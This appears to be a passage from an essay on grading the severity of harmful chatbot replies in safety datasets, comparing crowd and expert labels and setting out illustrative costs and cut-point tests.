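Better reviewers might not agree much more, because incident reports often leave out what a rater needs to know. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes some uncertainty in incident reporting as unavoidable. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) deal with inconsistent ratings by using only the order of the grades, but this doesn't correct the error when a rater calls a catastrophic incident moderate.

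*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful agreement figures. With help from ethics experts, the team described four levels of harm for each of 11 topics. Six annotators then graded 200 chatbot replies, with at least three people grading each one. Their agreement, measured by an alpha that accounts for the order of the grades, was 0.67. That just meets Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, but it measures agreement among the annotators, not with a separate panel of specialists.

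### What happens when severe cases land in the middle?

Suppose a safety test finds 1,000 harmful replies, of which 600 are mild, 300 moderate and 100 severe. The crowd recognises all of them as harmful but grades half of the severe ones as moderate. Its yes-or-no labels are all correct, but people who rely on its grades could treat 50 severe replies as moderate.

A developer might train a model to avoid such replies, giving each mild one a weight of 1, each moderate one 3 and each severe one 9. With correct grades, the 100 severe replies would carry 900 of the total weight of 2,400, or 37.5 per cent. Because the crowd graded 50 of them as moderate, they carry only 600 of 2,100, or 29 per cent. If those 50 are all of one kind, such as dangerous medical advice, training against that kind gets only a third of the intended weight. And if the developer's staff review only replies graded severe,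 they never see those 50.

Wrong grades can also reverse a comparison between chatbots. Suppose one chatbot gives 40 severe replies, all open threats, and another gives 60, all dangerous technical instructions. If the crowd recognises every threat as severe but only half of the instructions, the published counts are 40 and 30, and the second chatbot looks safer even though it gave a larger number of severe replies.

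Counts of the worst cases are especially sensitive to rating errors because they are usually small. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the MIT ratings of 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had a 5 (catastrophic). Wrongly lowering four of those ten would cut the count of catastrophic cases by 40 per cent but reduce overall accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. Wrongly raising 1 per cent of the other incidents to a 5 would more than double the original count.

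Which grading errors matter depends on how people later use the labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) turns the severity grades in PKU-SafeRLHF into yes-or-no training labels by splitting them at the median. A grading error then reverses the training label only if it moves the grade across the median. Dataset builders can't know where later users will split the scale, so they need to check every boundary between grades.

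### Define the grades and choose the reference

A grade should describe what could happen if someone acted on a reply, so raters can consider injury, lost money or how many people would suffer instead of how shocking the text is. It also helps to separate how bad the outcome would be from how much the reply contributes to it. PKU-SafeRLHF labels two answers about hacking a government database as severe, although both mostly describe deceptive emails and software flaws in general terms. The possible outcome is serious, but the answers may add little to what an attacker already knows.

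*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) scores a reply's practical danger, including how much expertise the harm would require, separately from whether the reply breaks a rule. It then adds the two scores, so a dataset builder who copied the idea would need to publish both to preserve the distinction.

The definitions should also state whether a grade means the same amount of harm in every category. Mylius does not claim this for the incident ratings, so a 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical injury may not be equally bad.

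Next, the builder has to decide whose judgement counts as correct. If the labels will enforce a company's policy, the reference labels should come from people who know the policy. If they are meant to predict injury, the reference labels should come from professionals in the relevant field. If they record how offensive people find something, the reference is the judgement of a suitably varied sample of the public, and experts have no special authority.

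Without that decision, a crowd and the experts may differ only because they apply different rules, as with the fireworks conversation in DICES.

### Test every cut point

Before paying for the full dataset, the builder should have several experts grade a sample with roughly equal numbers of items at each level. The experts should work independently at first, without seeing the crowd's answers or a model's suggestions. With 50 items at each of four levels, the sample has 200 items, and each of the three cut points has 100 items in the two levels it separates.

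Finding 50 severe items can be difficult. Hu and colleagues' annotators wrote 344 high-severity prompts, but only seven of the 1,250 replies were that severe. A builder can use crowd scores or a classifier to search for more, but both may overlook the same severe cases. The search should therefore include unflagged items from specialist subjects.

The crowd then grades the same items, and the builder turns those grades into a yes-or-no answer at each cut point. The figures below are invented. The last column shows how often one expert agrees with the rest of the panel, which is a fairer standard than 100 per cent agreement.

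| Cut point | Crowd agrees with the panel | One expert agrees with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any harm? | 94% | 96% |
| Is it at least moderate? | 85% | 87% |
| Is it severe? | 62% | 84% |

This crowd could supply three labels: none, mild, and moderate or worse. Experts would have to separate moderate from severe. If the crowd instead failed to separate mild from moderate, the builder would merge those two levels. The builder could not tell which levels to merge from a single overall agreement figure, or from a test of only the lowest boundary, like the one Lee and colleagues ran on their five-level scale.

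The sample size limits how firm these decisions can be. If the crowd agrees with the experts on 80 of 100 items at one cut point, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.078

or about ±8 percentage points. True agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent, so a builder who had set a pass mark of 75 per cent could not be confident that the crowd had passed. Halving the margin to ±4 points takes 400 items. The builder should also check whether the crowd's errors are mostly too high or too low. With only 50 items on each side of the cut point, each of those figures has a margin of about ±11 points.

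If a crowd fails only because its threshold differs from the experts', the builder can adjust it using expert-graded anchor items, then test the new threshold on fresh items. Comparisons between items need anchors too, because the safer of two answers can still be unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked 43,452 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and judged even the answer marked as safer to be unsafe in 82 per cent of them. A model that comes to prefer those answers may learn only to choose the less harmful of two harmful answers.

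During the main labelling, experts should grade every item whose crowd votes fall on both sides of an important cut point. They should also see items the crowd calls moderate as well as those it calls severe, because a crowd that avoids the top grade rates many of the worst cases as moderate.

The published dataset should include each person's ratings under an anonymous number, so that other researchers can estimate how strict each rater was. It should keep the experts' original grades separate from the label they settled on after discussion, and record whether raters had seen a model's suggestion.

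### What would 10,000 items cost?

In a hypothetical example, a builder has 10,000 chatbot replies. Crowd labels cost $0.10 each and expert grades cost $5 each. Ten crowd workers label each reply. The crowd flags 2,000 replies as possibly harmful, and three experts grade each of those.

| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels for everything | 10,000 × 10 × $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Expert grades for flagged replies | 2,000 × 3 × $5 | $30,000 |
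| Crowd and experts together | | $40,000 |
| Expert grades for everything | 10,000 × 3 × $5 | $150,000 |

The combined method saves $110,000, but its results depend on what the crowd fails to flag. Suppose 1,500 of the replies are harmful. Of these, 1,000 contain obvious harms, and the other 500 contain harms only an expert would recognise, such as a wrong dose or an unsafe chemical procedure. Suppose also that the crowd flags 95 per cent of the obvious harms and 20 per cent of the others.

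| | Obvious harms | Harms that need expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmful replies that the crowd flags | 950 | 100 |
| Severe replies | 100 | 200 |
| Severe replies that the crowd flags | 95 | 40 |

The experts receive 1,050 harmful replies and 950 false alarms. Even if they grade them all perfectly, 450 of the 1,500 harmful replies (30 per cent) stay in the dataset labelled as safe, including 165 of the 300 severe ones (55 per cent).

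These miss rates are invented, but the crowd in DICES did miss most of the conversations that experts called unsafe. *ExpGuard* (2026), a project on moderating specialised subjects, had domain experts check its test labels because other annotators often struggle with technical terms and concepts.

A better design would send replies on certain subjects to experts, regardless of how the crowd votes. An untrained person can usually tell that a reply is about medicine or chemistry without knowing whether it is dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 replies concern such subjects, including all 500 harms that need expertise, and the crowd has already flagged 200 of the 1,000. Experts could grade the other 800 for $12,000 and might find the 400 harms among them that the crowd missed.

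That leaves 7,200 replies that only the crowd has checked. For another $6,000, the experts could grade a random 400 of them. If 50 harmful replies remain among the 7,200, this audit should find about three. It wouldn't catch the others, but it would show whether the crowd is missing far more than the builder assumed. Including $3,000 for the initial test of 200 items, the project would cost $61,000, less than half the price of having experts grade everything.

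### Are grades worth the trouble?

The case for using only yes-or-no labels is that finer labels cost more and are wrong more often. In *ATBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, five reviewers checked the whole dataset before its release. They changed five safe-or-unsafe verdicts but 165 finer labels, which recorded the source of the risk, the type of failure and the type of harm. That averages 55 corrections for each of these three types of label. This is only indirect evidence about severity grades, because the finer labels name kinds of problem instead of grading severity.

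Grades may not improve detection either. In *BingoGuard*, the main model averaged 84.1 on public tests with training on severity levels and 84.5 without it. On the researchers' own test, it scored 79.2 with that training and 78.9 without it. These results don't support the abstract's claim that training on severity levels significantly improved detection. The results for BeaverTails-V are more favourable. Training on levels raised a moderation model's accuracy from 78 to 85 per cent and cut false alarms from 47 to 20 per cent of safe items, but it also raised the share of harmful items missed from 7 to 13 per cent.

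These are good arguments against using an untested grade, but weaker arguments for a plain "harmful" label, which also has a cut point, even if nobody has written it down. Yin and colleagues found that treating their mildest level as harmful made their model worse on other researchers' tests, probably because those tests count such replies as safe. Because their labels were graded, they could leave that level out of the training data without going through the replies again to find the mild ones, as they would have had to with yes-or-no labels.

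A single detection rate also doesn't show which harms a system misses. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, caught 59 per cent of the harmful replies in Yin and colleagues' test, but 10 per cent of those at the lowest severity level and 75 per cent of those at the highest. The model's confidence could not be used as a severity grade, because its average probability of "unsafe" did not rise steadily with severity. *FlexGuard* (2026) instead trains a model to give a continuous risk score, so that each platform can choose how strict to be. How well this works depends on how accurate the scores are near the threshold the platform chooses.

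Some researchers would rather keep all the ratings than reduce them to one label. A reply that ten raters all call "moderate" can have the same average as one they split evenly between "mild" and "severe", but the split reply needs another look. Keeping all the ratings also lets later users apply their own cutoffs and study disagreement between groups.

The full set of ratings is worth publishing even though some of the spread is noise, because publishing it adds almost no cost once the ratings are collected. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of people's ratings and found cases in which the same annotator gave very similar items scores at least 15 points apart. If annotators rate some items twice, later users can estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. Publishing every rating doesn't correct a crowd's bias, and a developer still has to decide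 whether to block a reply.

For most projects, the best default is probably to ask raters two explicit yes-or-no questions: whether a reply could cause any harm, and whether that harm would be bad enough to require a specific response, such as blocking the reply or alerting staff. The answers sort replies into three ordered levels, with only two boundaries to test. If the crowd can't answer the second question reliably, experts can answer it for the replies they review, and the builder can leave the rest without a severity grade instead of publishing a guess.
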